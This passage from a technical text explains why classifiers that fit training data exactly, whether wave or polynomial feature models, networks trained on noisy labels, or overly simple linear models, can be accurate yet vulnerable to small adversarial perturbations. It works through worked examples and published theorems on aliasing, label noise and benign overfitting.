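At a training point all the waves are at their crests, so K is 1. Just beside the training point, about two thirds of the waves are below zero at the same time, and K dips to a minimum of about −0.217. Smaller ripples follow and fade with distance. Farther away the waves are out of step and nearly cancel, so K stays close to zero and the score stays close to s.

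Narang and colleagues call this pattern spatial localization: the score is far more sensitive near the training points than elsewhere. The dip causes an error when it takes the score below zero, which happens if

s − 0.217(1 − s) < 0,

or s below about 0.178.

With 30 training points, 82 aliases and s = 0.1, the constant has a weight of 0.105 and each alias has a weight of only 0.011, but together the aliases carry 89% of the weight. The score is 1 at each training point, falls to −0.095 in the dips beside it, and is close to 0.1 almost everywhere else.

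The classifier makes errors on clean inputs where K is below −0.1/0.9 = −0.111. Only the first dip on each side of a training point is that deep. The errors therefore lie between 0.00046 and 0.00072 from each training point, in intervals about 0.00027 wide. Sixty such intervals cover about 0.8% of the inputs, which is the clean error.

Neighbouring training points are 1/15 apart, so every input lies within 1/30 of a training point and even closer to one of the dips beside that point. The adversarial error is therefore 100% at ε = 1/30. It is 32% at ε = 0.01 and 5% at ε = 0.001. Adversarial error is the sum of the training error, the generalization gap and the boundary error, which at ε = 1/30 are 0, 0.8 and 99.2 percentage points.

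The training points have the highest scores of any inputs, ten times the typical score, yet moving one by 0.00046 flips its label. An input midway between two training points has a score of about 0.1 and must move 0.033 to flip. A large score therefore doesn't mean that an input is robust here. Gradient attacks can also fail, because the slope is exactly zero at each training point and small steps from elsewhere can stop in a ripple. Narang and colleagues instead use the places where the score crosses zero, which lets them bound the share of inputs near an error. A large Lipschitz constant would show only that the score is steep somewhere.

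Adding features can reduce the clean error without reducing the adversarial error. With 164 aliases instead of 82, and a stronger preference for the constant to keep s at 0.1, the dips are half as wide and the clean error is 0.4%. But the dips are just as deep, and the adversarial error at 1/30 is still 100%.

### The Gibbs and Runge phenomena

Dips that become narrower without becoming shallower are characteristic of the Gibbs phenomenon. When a finite number of sines and cosines approximates a square wave that jumps from −1 to 1, the approximation overshoots near the jump, reaching about 1.18 instead of 1. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump, but its height tends to about 9% of the jump, not to zero. Narang and colleagues explain the dips in a similar way. A minimum-norm fit with many aliases approximates a narrow spike at each training point, and a finite set of waves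 cannot form a spike without oscillating on both sides.

The ringing comes from an abrupt cutoff, because the penalty is the same for every alias up to the highest frequency and the model has no aliases beyond it. If the penalty instead rises with frequency so that the alias weights fall linearly towards zero, their sum, together with a small part of the constant, forms the Fejér kernel, which is never negative. With 82 aliases and s = 0.1 again, the score peaks at 1 at every training point and never falls below 0.1, so clean error and adversarial error are both zero at any budget.

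This smoother fit also loses most of the constant. Its average squared difference from the correct score of 1 is 0.80, almost the same as the 0.81 of the fit with dips. So two exact fits can be about equally poor estimates of the true function, even though one is completely robust and an adversary can defeat the other everywhere. Aliasing pushes the score close to the decision boundary, and the shape of the penalty determines whether it crosses.

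The Runge phenomenon is the better-known problem with polynomials. A polynomial of degree k that passes through k + 1 evenly spaced points can oscillate wildly near the ends of the interval, and raising the degree can make this worse. Carl Runge's example from 1901 was the function 1/(1 + 25x²) on [−1, 1]. The degree-10 polynomial through 11 evenly spaced points of this curve equals 1.92 at x = 0.95, where the function is 0.04.

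The same thing can happen to a classifier. Let the true label be +1 between −0.5 and 0.5 and −1 elsewhere, and take the 11 points −1, −0.8, …, 1 with their correct labels. Only one polynomial of degree 10 or less fits them all. At x = 0.9, between two training points labelled −1, its score is +3.3. The polynomial gives the wrong label from about 0.828 to 0.995, so moving the training point at 1 left by about 0.005 flips its predicted label, even though the true boundary is 0.5 away.

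In Runge's case the number of features equals the number of examples, so only one polynomial fits the examples exactly. Its errors at each end of the interval cover 8% of the inputs, which is enough for an ordinary test set to reveal them. In the wave example the model has 164 times as many features as examples, and the regions where it errs are so narrow that the clean error is below 1%.

### When classification succeeds and robustness fails

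Narang and colleagues use two exponents to describe what happens as the sample size n grows. The exponent p sets the number of features, B = n^p, so a larger p means more aliases. The exponent q sets the preference for the constant feature. The penalty on the constant's squared weight is lower than the penalty on any other feature's by a factor of about n^(p−q), so a larger q means a weaker preference. At q = p, the penalty is the same for all features.

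The number of aliases grows in proportion to n^(p−1), while the preference for the constant grows as n^(p−q). The weight that the constant keeps is therefore roughly

a = 1/(1 + n^(q−1)).

For q < 1, the preference grows faster than the number of aliases, so a tends to 1 and the learned score approaches the constant. Regression (predicting the score's value, measured by squared error), classification and robustness all succeed.

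For 1 < q < p, the aliases dominate the fit and a tends to zero. Regression fails in the limit, doing no better than always predicting zero. Classification still succeeds because the remaining constant keeps the score above zero outside a small neighbourhood of each training point. The clean error shrinks at least as fast as n^(q−p), up to a constant factor, but the adversarial error at ε = 1/n reaches 100%. For q > p, classification also fails, with a clean error of 50%.

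These are limits for large n. With 30 training points and p = 2.5, there are about 4,930 features and 82 aliases, and the formula for f gives the following values.

| q | Surviving part s | Lowest score | Squared error | Clean error | Adversarial error at ε = 1/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.63 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.81 | 0.8% | 100% |
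| 2.2 | 0.01 | −0.20 | 0.97 | 12% | 100% |
| 2.5 | 0 | −0.22 | 0.99 | 50% | 100% |

At q = 1.2 the classifier is robust, although the theory predicts failure for any q between 1 and p. With only 30 examples, too much of the constant survives for the dips to reach zero. Errors appear once n exceeds about 4.6^(1/(q−1)), where s reaches its critical value of 0.178. That is about 11 examples for q = 1.63 and about 2,000 for q = 1.2. More data can therefore make a robust classifier vulnerable, though the extra data are not the only cause, since the number of features also grows as n^p.

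Training error is zero in every row, so comparing training and test accuracy shows no overfitting at q = 1.2 and almost none at q = 1.63. The squared error is also zero on the training points, but on new inputs it is 0.44 and 0.81 respectively, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. Clean classification error does not reveal this overfitting because it depends only on the sign of the score. When the label is 1, a score of 0.1 counts as correct, although it is only a tenth of the score at a training point. It is therefore useful to check the scores on held-out data as well as the predicted labels. A large drop in the size of the scores from training to test data is a warning sign of adversarial vulnerability, but the Fejér example shows that it is not proof.

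Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues had already found in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (2020) that classification can succeed where regression fails. For independent Gaussian features, they proved that this happens only up to q = (p + 1)/2, and they left open what happens to wave features beyond that point. The 2021 analysis extends the successful range for waves to q = p.

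The results differ because independent features spread the unwanted part of the score over all inputs like random noise, while waves concentrate most of it in peaks at the training points, where it pushes the score in the correct direction. If the aliases contributed Gaussian noise of the same variance at every input, the clean error in the table would be about 7% instead of 0.8% at q = 1.63, and 41% instead of 12% at q = 2.2. This concentration makes the classifier accurate on ordinary inputs, but it also puts a misclassified point close to every input.

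The minimum-norm interpolator fits labels as numbers, whereas logistic regression does not. But when some weight vector classifies all the training data correctly, gradient descent on the logistic loss tends towards the hard-margin support vector machine, which uses the shortest weight vector for which y·f(x) is at least 1 at every training point. Muthukumar and colleagues (2020) prove that, with enough Gaussian features, y·f(x) equals exactly 1 at every training point, so the support vector machine and the minimum-norm interpolator are the same classifier. They also coincide in the evenly spaced example, because symmetry makes all the training points equivalent. Logistic regression on the same scaled features would therefore approach the same dips if trained for long enough.

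### Randomly placed training points

Real training data do not lie on a grid. Narang and colleagues repeated the experiment with training points drawn uniformly at random. The learned score still had peaks at the training points and narrow dips next to them. Adversarial examples appeared at about the same level of surviving signal, though the transition was more gradual.

The adversarial error at ε = 1/n no longer tended to 100%, because random points leave gaps. An interval that extends 1/n on each side of a test input covers a fraction 1/n of the whole range. The chance that all n training points miss it is

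(1 − 1/n)^n,

which tends to 1/e, or about 37%. The adversarial error should therefore tend to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, and the experiments agreed. The calculation is a heuristic: it assumes that every training point has an error on both sides, however close its neighbours are. On the same assumption, a budget of 3/n would raise the figure to about 95%.

### Random features and double descent

In many models, as the number of features grows, test error falls, rises to a peak where there are about as many features as training examples, and then falls again. This pattern is called double descent. At the peak, the model has just enough features to fit every label, so the fit often needs very large weights. Beyond the peak, many exact fits exist, and the minimum-norm solution is the one with the smallest weight norm.

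Muthukumar and colleagues (2019) give an example with ten noisy measurements of the constant 1. Each feature equals 1 plus a little independent noise. Test error peaks at ten features and declines as more are added, because an average of many such features is closer to the constant than any one of them.

Narang and colleagues built a similar model from waves. Each new feature is a random mixture of the original B waves, with the constant more strongly represented than any other wave. The model resembles a neural network in which training adjusts only the last layer and leaves the earlier layers at their random starting values. With 40 training points and p = 2, the regression error, the classification error and the error under attack all showed double descent and approached their values for the original waves as the number of random features grew.

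Adding features therefore reduces both clean and adversarial error in this model, but neither falls below that of the wave classifier. For q between 1 and p, the wave classifier's clean error tends to zero and its adversarial error tends to 100% as the sample grows. So test error can keep falling beyond the peak even when an adversary can defeat the resulting classifier on almost every input.

The theorem behind this convergence requires the number of random features to grow faster than n^(6p−1) for clean error, which is about 4 × 10^17 for 40 points and p = 2. The requirement for adversarial error is slightly weaker when q > 1. The experiments came close to the limit with far fewer features, so the condition is probably much stronger than necessary.

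When the number of random features is well below B, adversarial examples still occur, but they are no longer concentrated near the training points. The classifier then also gives weight to waves that are not aliases of the constant, and their contributions are scattered across the interval. The exact calculation depends on adversarial examples being concentrated near the training points.

### From waves to polynomials

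Narang and colleagues also replaced the waves with Legendre polynomials, which begin with 1, x and (3x² − 1)/2. Legendre polynomials up to degree k can form exactly the same functions as ordinary powers up to degree k. With evenly spaced training points, the learned score had the familiar peak and dip at each point and closely resembled the Dirichlet kernel. As n grew, the clean error fell for every value of q that they tested, while the adversarial error showed a transition like the one for randomly placed waves. These results are experimental, without a proof, and involve extremely high degrees, about 900 for thirty training points at p = 2.

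Ordinary monomials 1, x, x², … may behave differently, because the minimum norm depends on the basis as well as the functions it can form. Suppose one of the training points is x = 0. All the monomials except the constant are zero there, so the constant's weight must be exactly 1 to fit the label. The constant then fits every other training point too, and any other nonzero weight would only increase the norm. The minimum-norm interpolator is therefore the correct constant function at any degree. The argument also works with many inputs and with any fixed rescaling of the monomials, including that of a polynomial kernel with a positive constant term. It fails if the mean is subtracted from each feature after expansion, since the features are then no longer zero at x = 0.

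Even without a training point at zero, unscaled monomials can give a score very close to 1 everywhere on the interval. With 30 evenly spaced points at ±1/30, ±3/30, …, ±29/30, the limit of the score as the degree grows is within a trillionth of 1 throughout the interval. High powers are almost zero except near the ends of the interval, so they are poor substitutes for the constant. High-degree Legendre polynomials oscillate across the whole interval and can replace the constant much more easily.

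The same polynomials can therefore produce a vulnerable classifier in one basis and a perfectly robust one in another. Monomials are safe in this example only because the labels are constant. In the Runge example, where the labels change sign, the degree-10 fit is unique, so it oscillates in every basis. When there are more features than examples and the labels change sign, the result depends on the penalty. Neither the theorem for waves nor the Legendre experiment establishes how monomials behave in that case.

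### More than one input

Aliasing can occur with any number of inputs, because it requires only more features than training examples. In Chang and colleagues' degree-2 digit classifier, the features outnumber the training images by 271,899, so at least that many independent directions in weight space leave every training score unchanged. With a single input and n training examples, the polynomial would need a degree of at least n to have one such direction.

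These directions may not produce dips near the training images, and even if they do, most test inputs may be too far away to be affected. If each coordinate lies between −1 and 1, 30 points are enough in one dimension to put every input within 1/30 of a training point. In ten dimensions, the same coverage in the ℓ∞ norm takes 30^10 points, or about 590 trillion. Errors beside the training points therefore imply errors beside every input only when the data are densely sampled. Narang and colleagues mention in their introduction that the findings extend to inputs of more than one dimension, but they present no experiments on such inputs.

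Other work on inputs of fixed dimension mostly measures average regression error on noisy labels. *Mind the spikes* (2023) notes that minimum-norm interpolation with standard kernels does not converge to the true function in this setting, however large the sample. Specially designed kernels do converge, because they combine a smooth fit with a very narrow spike at each training point. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) also studies when exact fitting is harmful in fixed dimension. An adversary may still be able to reach a spike that does little harm to average error, as in the wave example.

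Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, consider every possible exact fit, not only the minimum-norm one. For smooth functions of any fixed number of inputs, they find that exact fitting adds a term to the best achievable adversarial error. This term depends on the label noise and vanishes when there is none. So with clean labels, some exact fit is about as robust as any other method, as the constant function is in the wave example, and the vulnerability comes from the choice of fit. With noisy labels, no exact fit avoids the added error, because every exact fit must pass through the wrong values.

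## How fitting noisy labels damages robustness

A classifier that fits every training label exactly also fits the wrong ones. If a training image of a 3 is labelled 8, the classifier must predict 8 for that image. Any other 3 within ε of it then counts towards adversarial error, because the adversary can turn it into the mislabelled image. Clean error can stay almost the same, because the region where the classifier is wrong can be as small as a single point, and test inputs almost never land on that point.

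### Counting the vulnerable inputs

Suppose the inputs lie evenly around a circle of circumference 1 and the true label is +1 everywhere. Each of 1,000 training labels has a 2% chance of being wrong, so about 20 are wrong. The least harmful classifier that fits every training label predicts −1 at those 20 points and +1 everywhere else, so its clean error is zero.

Now let the adversary move an input by up to 0.02. A given training example lies within reach of a test input with a probability of 4%, and its label is wrong with a probability of 2%, so both are true with a probability of 0.0008. The chance that this happens for at least one of the 1,000 examples is

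1 − (1 − 0.0008)^1000 ≈ 0.55.

The adversarial error is therefore 55%. In general it is 1 − (1 − ηp)^n, where η is the noise rate, n is the sample size and p is the chance that a training example lies within ε of a test input. It depends mainly on nηp, the expected number of wrong labels within that distance. With 5,000 examples the adversarial error rises to 98%, and with 1,000 examples and a budget of 0.001 it is 4%, while the clean error is zero in every case.

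Because a polynomial score is continuous, an error at one point extends to nearby points. Take a polynomial of degree k that stays between −1 and 1 on the interval [−1, 1] and equals −1 at a mislabelled example at x = 0. The inequality behind the Chebyshev distances implies that the score stays negative for at least sin(π/(2k)) on each side. This one wrong label adds at least 1.6% to clean error at degree 100 and at least 0.16% at degree 1,000. With an attack budget of 0.1, it makes at least 11.6% of inputs vulnerable at degree 100 and at least 10.2% at degree 1,000. A higher degree can therefore make memorised noise almost harmless on clean inputs while barely reducing the harm under attack.

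### A theorem for every exact fit

Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2021), in *How Benign is Benign Overfitting?*, turned the count into a theorem about any classifier with zero training error on noisy labels. They assume that N balls of radius ρ together contain at least a share c1 of the data, that each ball contains at least a share c2/N, and that the true label is the same throughout each ball. Noise flips each training label independently with probability η. If the sample size n is at least

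(N / (ηc2)) · log(N/δ),

then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the adversarial error at budget 2ρ is at least c1.

The proof bounds the probability that some ball contains no mislabeled training example. Each training example has a probability of at least ηc2/N of landing in a given ball with a wrong label, and the probability that none of the n examples does so is at most δ/N. Summing over the N balls gives a bound of δ. Two points in the same ball are at most 2ρ apart, so the adversary can move any input in the ball to a mislabeled example that the classifier has fit. If ten equal balls hold all the data and 1% of labels are wrong, about 5,300 examples are enough to make the adversarial error 100% with 95% confidence.

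A classifier can avoid this result by leaving some wrong labels unfitted. Sanyal and colleagues construct data on short intervals around whole numbers, where the true label depends on the binary digits of the nearest whole number. One family of classifiers must give each interval a single label, so it cannot fit a wrong label among correct ones. Its best member gives each interval the majority label and has zero clean error and zero adversarial error for budgets below 1/4. Another family can label individual points differently from the rest of their interval. It reaches zero training error and zero clean error, but given enough data, every member that fits the training data exactly has an adversarial error of at least 10%.

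### Experiments with MNIST and CIFAR-10

Sanyal and colleagues first tested a toy problem built from two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1. They made 4,000 training examples by adding Gaussian noise to the pixels, and flipped some of the labels. They then trained a four-layer fully connected network and attacked it with perturbations of up to 64/255 (about 0.25) in ℓ∞ norm.

The variance of the pixel noise determined whether the network could memorise wrong labels. At a variance of 0.1, the examples of each digit were too similar to tell apart, so the training error stayed high while the clean and adversarial errors stayed low. At 0.5, the network fitted every label, the clean error rose and the adversarial error rose even more. At 0.3, the network ignored the flipped labels while their share was small, and both errors were zero. Once it began to memorise them, the adversarial error climbed rapidly,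 although the clean error remained very low.

Sanyal and colleagues also found that, in the network's internal representation, most adversarial examples had moved close to mislabelled training examples, as the geometric argument predicts. The network fitted the correct labels first. By iteration 20 it already separated the two digits well and had far fewer adversarial examples than at iteration 160, when it had fitted the noisy labels too.

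They gave random labels to a chosen share of the training images in the full MNIST data and in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. As that share increased, adversarial error rose sharply and clean error grew much more slowly, both for a convolutional network on MNIST and for three standard architectures on CIFAR-10 (ResNet18, DenseNet121 and VGG19). Networks are also vulnerable without added noise, so these experiments show that noise makes the problem worse, not that it is the only cause.

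Adversarial training reduces memorisation of noisy labels. With random labels on 15% of MNIST, an ordinary network fitted every training label, while an adversarially trained one with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 failed to fit 997, of which 994 were wrong. But the adversarially trained network apparently still fitted about seven in eight of the wrong labels, since a random label is right one time in ten and about 8,100 of the 60,000 training labels would therefore be wrong.

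Wrong labels also occur naturally in both datasets. Sanyal and colleagues identified some of them and found that ordinary training fitted them all, while two forms of robust training fitted none. Robust training also tends not to fit unusual but correctly labelled images, which lowers accuracy on similar test images. A ResNet-50's clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.25% with ordinary training to 81.62% with adversarial training at an ℓ2 budget of 1.

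### A law for any distribution, and its limits

Real images may not fall into balls that each contain one class. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed that assumption. Let N be the covering number of the data, the smallest number of balls of radius ε/2 that cover every possible input. If

n ≥ (8N/η) · log(2N/δ),

then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits the noisy labels has an adversarial error of at least 25%.

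The figure of 25% comes from halving twice. At least half the data belong to one of the two classes, so the proof considers only that class. Balls that each hold less than 1/(2N) of it hold less than half of it in total, so the proof can discard them. Each remaining ball holds enough data to receive a wrong label with high probability. This generality increases the number of examples required. For an interval of length 1, a budget of 0.1, 1% noise and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 48,000 examples, whereas evenly spread inputs reach an expected adversarial error of 25% with 144.

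In high dimensions, the required sample is impossibly large. Covering all possible 784-pixel images at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 takes 5^784 balls, about 10^548. Paleka and Sanyal also prove that no general argument can make the requirement much smaller. Their example uses inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions and a classifier that is wrong only at the mislabelled training examples. With 1.01^d training examples and an ℓ2 budget below 1/4, the classifier's adversarial error tends to zero as d grows, at any noise rate, because the training points are too far apart for isolated errors to affect much of the sphere. For d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, 1.01^d is about 19 trillion.

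The CIFAR-10 networks must therefore misclassify regions larger than isolated points, or images must be concentrated in a very small part of the input space. Paleka and Sanyal tested the second explanation with a short calculation. If images had k effective dimensions, the share within ε of a wrong label would depend on ηε^k, where η is the noise rate. DenseNet121 reached an adversarial error of 80% at a budget of 0.001 with 70% noise, and at 0.004 with 10% noise. This formula can explain both results only if 4^k = 7, or k is about 1.4, which is far too small for photographs.

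Paleka and Sanyal suggest that the learning rule enlarges the regions a classifier mislabels, especially in directions where the data do not vary. In their illustration, all the data lie on a line in a plane. A classifier can fit a wrong label with a T-shaped region whose stem touches the line at one point and whose wide head lies just above the line. An adversary can then reach the head from many places on the line by moving an input straight up. This example is not a theorem about networks, and they only conjecture that networks with one hidden layer need just a polynomial number of examples to become vulnerable.

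Robustness also depends on which images are mislabeled. Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet34 networks to fit labels from human annotators, of which about 9% were wrong on CIFAR-10 and about 40% on CIFAR-100. Uniformly random errors at the same rates reduced robustness more, and on CIFAR-10 the network that fit human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. People tend to mislabel unusual images, which have few test images near them, so p in the formula for the count is smaller for these errors.

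### Benign overfitting

Overfitting is benign when a model fits noisy training data exactly but still performs almost as well as possible on clean test data. Whether overfitting is benign depends on the data as well as the model. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* reports that a ResNet overfits benignly on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, a much larger image collection.

Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, study this regime in linear regression, where the labels are noisy numbers. The adversary can change each input by at most ε in ℓ2 norm, and risk is the squared distance from the true function. They prove that the risk of the minimum-norm interpolator can tend to zero without an attack and to infinity with one, even though the true function is robust.

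Suppose one input has variance 1 and a true weight of 1, and a million irrelevant inputs each have a variance of one millionth. There are 1,000 training examples, and the noise in their labels has variance 1. Each example's irrelevant inputs form a vector of length about 1, and the vectors of any two examples are nearly perpendicular. The interpolator can therefore fit an error ξ in one label by adding ξ times that example's vector to its weights on those inputs. This changes the prediction by ξ at that example and by very little at the others.

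On a new input, each of these 1,000 additions typically contributes about 0.001, with a random sign. They mostly cancel, so together they shift the prediction by only about 0.03. Including the error in the useful weight, the excess squared error is about 0.002, so the overfitting is benign. But the additions are nearly perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up and the weight vector has a length of about √1,000, or 32. A perturbation of length 0.1 along this vector shifts the prediction by 3.2, while a perturbation of that length can change the true function by at most 0.1.

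More generally, if the irrelevant inputs have total variance s and the noise has variance σ², the squared length of the weight vector is at least of order nσ²/s. Hao and Zhang prove that the risk under attack grows without limit whenever σ² is much larger than s/n. Without noise, the minimum-norm interpolator is a projection of the true weight vector, so it is never longer than the true vector or more sensitive to changes in the features. The wave classifier in the previous section was vulnerable despite its clean labels because the adversary changed x, and a function with small weights on high-frequency waves can still be steep in x.

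### Why a ridge penalty may not help

Ridge regression seems the obvious remedy because it penalises the squared length of the weight vector, and it works in the example. A suitable penalty reduces that length from 32 to about 1.4, so the same perturbation shifts the prediction by 0.14. The clean excess error also falls slightly, to 0.0018. The penalty can discard the irrelevant inputs because one high-variance input contains the whole signal.

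Hao and Zhang give conditions under which no single penalty keeps both clean and adversarial risk low. The true weights must be spread over many directions, the variances of those directions must fall off slowly, and the noise must not be too large relative to the signal. A penalty strong enough to suppress the memorised noise then also suppresses part of the signal. They prove that, for every penalty, the sum of two quantities tends to infinity: the adversarial risk divided by ε², and the clean risk relative to the interpolator's (scaled by the squared length of the true weights).

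The clean risk of a strongly penalised fit may still tend to zero, but much more slowly than the interpolator's. The theorem therefore rules out a ridge fit that is robust and improves on clean data as fast as the interpolator, but it does not show that every robust ridge fit is inaccurate. Hao and Zhang also note that if the variances or the true weights fall off quickly, keeping only the leading directions gives good results on both clean risk and robustness.

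### The best that any exact fit can do

With noisy labels, other exact fits cannot escape the damage either, as Peng and Yang found by comparing minimax risks in regression. To find a minimax risk, take each method's risk on the function that suits it worst, within a given class of functions, and then choose the method for which this worst case is lowest. For functions of d inputs with smoothness β (roughly, the number of bounded derivatives), the minimax risk under attack is, up to constant factors,

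ε^(2 min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

The first term reflects how much the true function can change within the budget, and the second is the usual error from learning from n noisy examples.

The term that exact fitting adds is the expected largest squared label error within ε of a random input. Its size depends on nε^d, which is proportional to the expected number of training examples within that distance. The quantity nηp plays a similar role in the count for classifiers. If nε^d is small, the extra term is about nε^d. Otherwise, the risk no longer tends to zero. Once nε^d exceeds a constant multiple of log n, the risk grows like log(nε^d), so an exact fit is eventually worse than always predicting zero.

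Fitting noisy labels leads to what Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. At a fixed perturbation budget, more data put more noisy labels within reach of every input, so the largest error among them grows. Fitting the data slightly less closely does not help much, because a fit that passes within a constant multiple of the noise's standard deviation of every label can still suffer this damage. Unless the budget is very small, avoiding the damage requires the allowed distance between the fit and the labels to grow roughly like √(log n), the rate at which the largest of n Gaussian errors grows.

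In a simulation, Peng and Yang drew 80 examples of the function x³ − x on [−2, 2] and added noise with variance 0.5 to the labels. Their baseline was local polynomial regression of degree 7, which fits a polynomial to the examples near each input. They modified this fit only at the training points, moving it to within a chosen distance of each label. They also tested methods that fit the labels exactly. The table gives the median risk over 100 repetitions.

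| Method | Risk without attack | Risk at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same, within 0.91 of each label | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Same, within 0.3 of each label | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Exact fit with a narrow spike at each label | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Exact fit by a minimum-norm neural network | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first three methods have identical risk without an attack because they differ only at 80 isolated points. Under attack, the closest of these fits has three times the risk of the baseline. The neural network's results varied widely between repetitions. It already performed poorly without an attack, so its overfitting was not benign.

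### Early stopping and the neural tangent kernel

Stopping training before the model fits the noise is another way to avoid an exact fit. Theorists can analyse early stopping in very wide neural networks, whose weights barely change during training. Such a network behaves almost like a linear model whose fixed features are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to each weight at the start of training. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the inner product of these feature vectors for two inputs, just as the polynomial kernel is the inner product of their polynomial feature vectors.

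Training a kernel model with squared loss and very small steps fits independent components of the labels at different rates. After time t, the unfitted share of a component is e^(−μt), where μ is its eigenvalue. When training has fitted 99% of a component with μ = 1, it has fitted only 0.5% of one with μ = 0.001. Smooth patterns tend to have large eigenvalues, while label noise is spread over all the components, so the model fits most of the noise late. The toy MNIST network similarly learned the digits by iteration 20 and the wrong labels afterwards.

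Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) prove in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* that early stopping can be optimal for these networks in regression. They consider Sobolev spaces, which contain functions whose derivatives up to a given order s have a finite average square. The minimax risk under attack has the same form as before, with s in place of β, and a network trained with early stopping attains it. If training continues until the network fits every label, the result is the minimum-norm interpolant, whose risk under attack diverges.

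Hou and colleagues also examine one of the spiky kernels whose exact fits converge to the true function on clean inputs. The kernel's adversarial risk still diverges after a finite training time. Hao and Zhang had already extended their result to two-layer NTK networks, but Hou and colleagues object that Hao and Zhang's assumptions about the true function effectively turn the network back into a linear model.

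### From regression to classification

Sanyal and colleagues proved theorems about classifiers, as did Paleka and Sanyal. The theorems by Hao and Zhang, Peng and Yang, and Hou and colleagues are about regression, and classification can succeed where regression fails, as the wave classifier did on clean inputs.

Guarantees of robustness carry over from regression to classification more easily than proofs of vulnerability. Suppose labels are ±1, noise flips 10% of them, and the classes are far enough apart for a smooth function to pass between them. The average label at an input is then 0.8 or −0.8. An attack can change the sign of the learned score only if it moves the score at least 0.8 away from this average, which is a squared error of at least 0.64. The adversarial error is therefore at most the adversarial risk divided by 0.64, so a risk of 0.05 guarantees an adversarial error below 8%.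 Applying the early-stopping theorem here would still take some work, because it assumes noise that is independent of the input, whereas flipping labels produces noise of 0.2 or −1.8 in one class and −0.2 or 1.8 in the other.

In the other direction, Hao and Zhang's result suggests that a linear classifier in the same regime is vulnerable, because the smallest perturbation that changes its prediction has size |f(x)|/‖w‖2, and ‖w‖2 grows without limit. A proof would have to show that |f(x)| grows more slowly than ‖w‖2, and would have to allow for label noise whose variance depends on the input.

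Hao and Zhang's adversary can change every feature independently, but polynomial features are all computed from the same raw input, so a long weight vector does not by itself establish vulnerability to changes in that input. Peng and Yang's bound avoids this problem because their adversary changes the raw input and the bound holds for every exact fit, including a polynomial one. However, the bound assumes a fixed number of inputs d as the sample size n grows. With 784 inputs, nε^d is negligible for any realistic sample and small perturbation budget ε.

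## Why classifiers with too little capacity can also be vulnerable

The logistic regression used to distinguish 3s from 7s had a straight boundary and hardly overfitted, yet an adversary could make it misclassify 99% of the test digits. Some classifiers are vulnerable because they are too simple for the task, and adding polynomial features can make them less vulnerable.

### The linear explanation and a reply

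An 8-bit image does not record differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should ignore them. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a linear classifier cannot ignore them, because the worst-case shift in its score grows with the number of inputs. If the weights have an average magnitude of 0.05, changing every input by 1/255 can shift the score by up to 0.15 for 784 inputs, and by up to 29.5 for the 150,528 inputs of a 224×224 colour image.

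A linear score also has the same slope everywhere, so it cannot be flat around each training point and still give different points different scores. A neural network with enough hidden units can do both, although ordinary training does not push it to. On MNIST, a one-step gradient attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.25 raised the error of a shallow linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a more flexible network to 89.4%. Part of that difference may arise because the attack only approximates the worst-case perturbation for the network.

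Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the score w·x also grows with the number of inputs. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, w·x and w·δ grow in the same proportion, so adding inputs doesn't make the attack more effective. To test this, they enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels, added a little noise to both versions and trained a linear support vector machine on each. Both classifiers had a clean error of 2.7%. To make them misclassify 99% of the test digits, the perturbations needed an ℓ2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The typical change per pixel was 0.16 in both cases, although the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

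Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear task without adversarial examples. Each 100×100 image has random noise in its left half, and its right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear support vector machine learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. An adversary has to turn the whole right half mid-grey to reach the decision boundary, and a person would also find the resulting image ambiguous. Tanay and Griffin conclude that neither linearity nor high dimension is enough to cause adversarial examples. They attribute them to boundaries that tilt towards the data along directions in which the data hardly vary.

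The two arguments fit together once the strength of each input's signal enters the calculation. Let the two classes be equally common, with means at +μ and −μ. The average of y·f(x)/‖w‖1, which is the minimal ℓ∞ perturbation with a minus sign for misclassified inputs, is then

w·μ / ‖w‖1.

This is a weighted average of the signals in the individual inputs, so the number of inputs cancels out, as Tanay and Griffin argue. But with many inputs, a linear classifier can be accurate even when every signal is weak, and then the average is small.

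For example, let each input equal 0.1y plus independent Gaussian noise with variance 1, and let the classifier add the inputs. Increasing the number of inputs from 100 to 784 lowers the clean error from 16% to 0.3%. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, which exceeds the signal of 0.1, the same increase raises the adversarial error from 84% to 99.7%. Under a budget of 0.05, it lowers the adversarial error from 31% to 8%. More inputs make this classifier more robust to perturbations weaker than the signal and less robust to stronger ones.

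### Many weak features in regression

In *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, Ribeiro and Schön construct a regression problem in which, as the number of features m grows, the clean risk tends to zero while the risk under attack grows without limit. The target y is drawn from a standard Gaussian, and each feature has mean y/√m and variance 1/m. (The printed definition gives other values, but the results require these.) A model that gives every feature a weight of 1/√m predicts y with a clean risk of 1/m, the variance of its error.

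The sum of the absolute weights is √m, so an adversary who can change every feature by δ shifts the prediction by δ√m. Averaging the squared error over the Gaussian noise gives an adversarial risk of

1/m + 2δ√(2/π) + δ²m.

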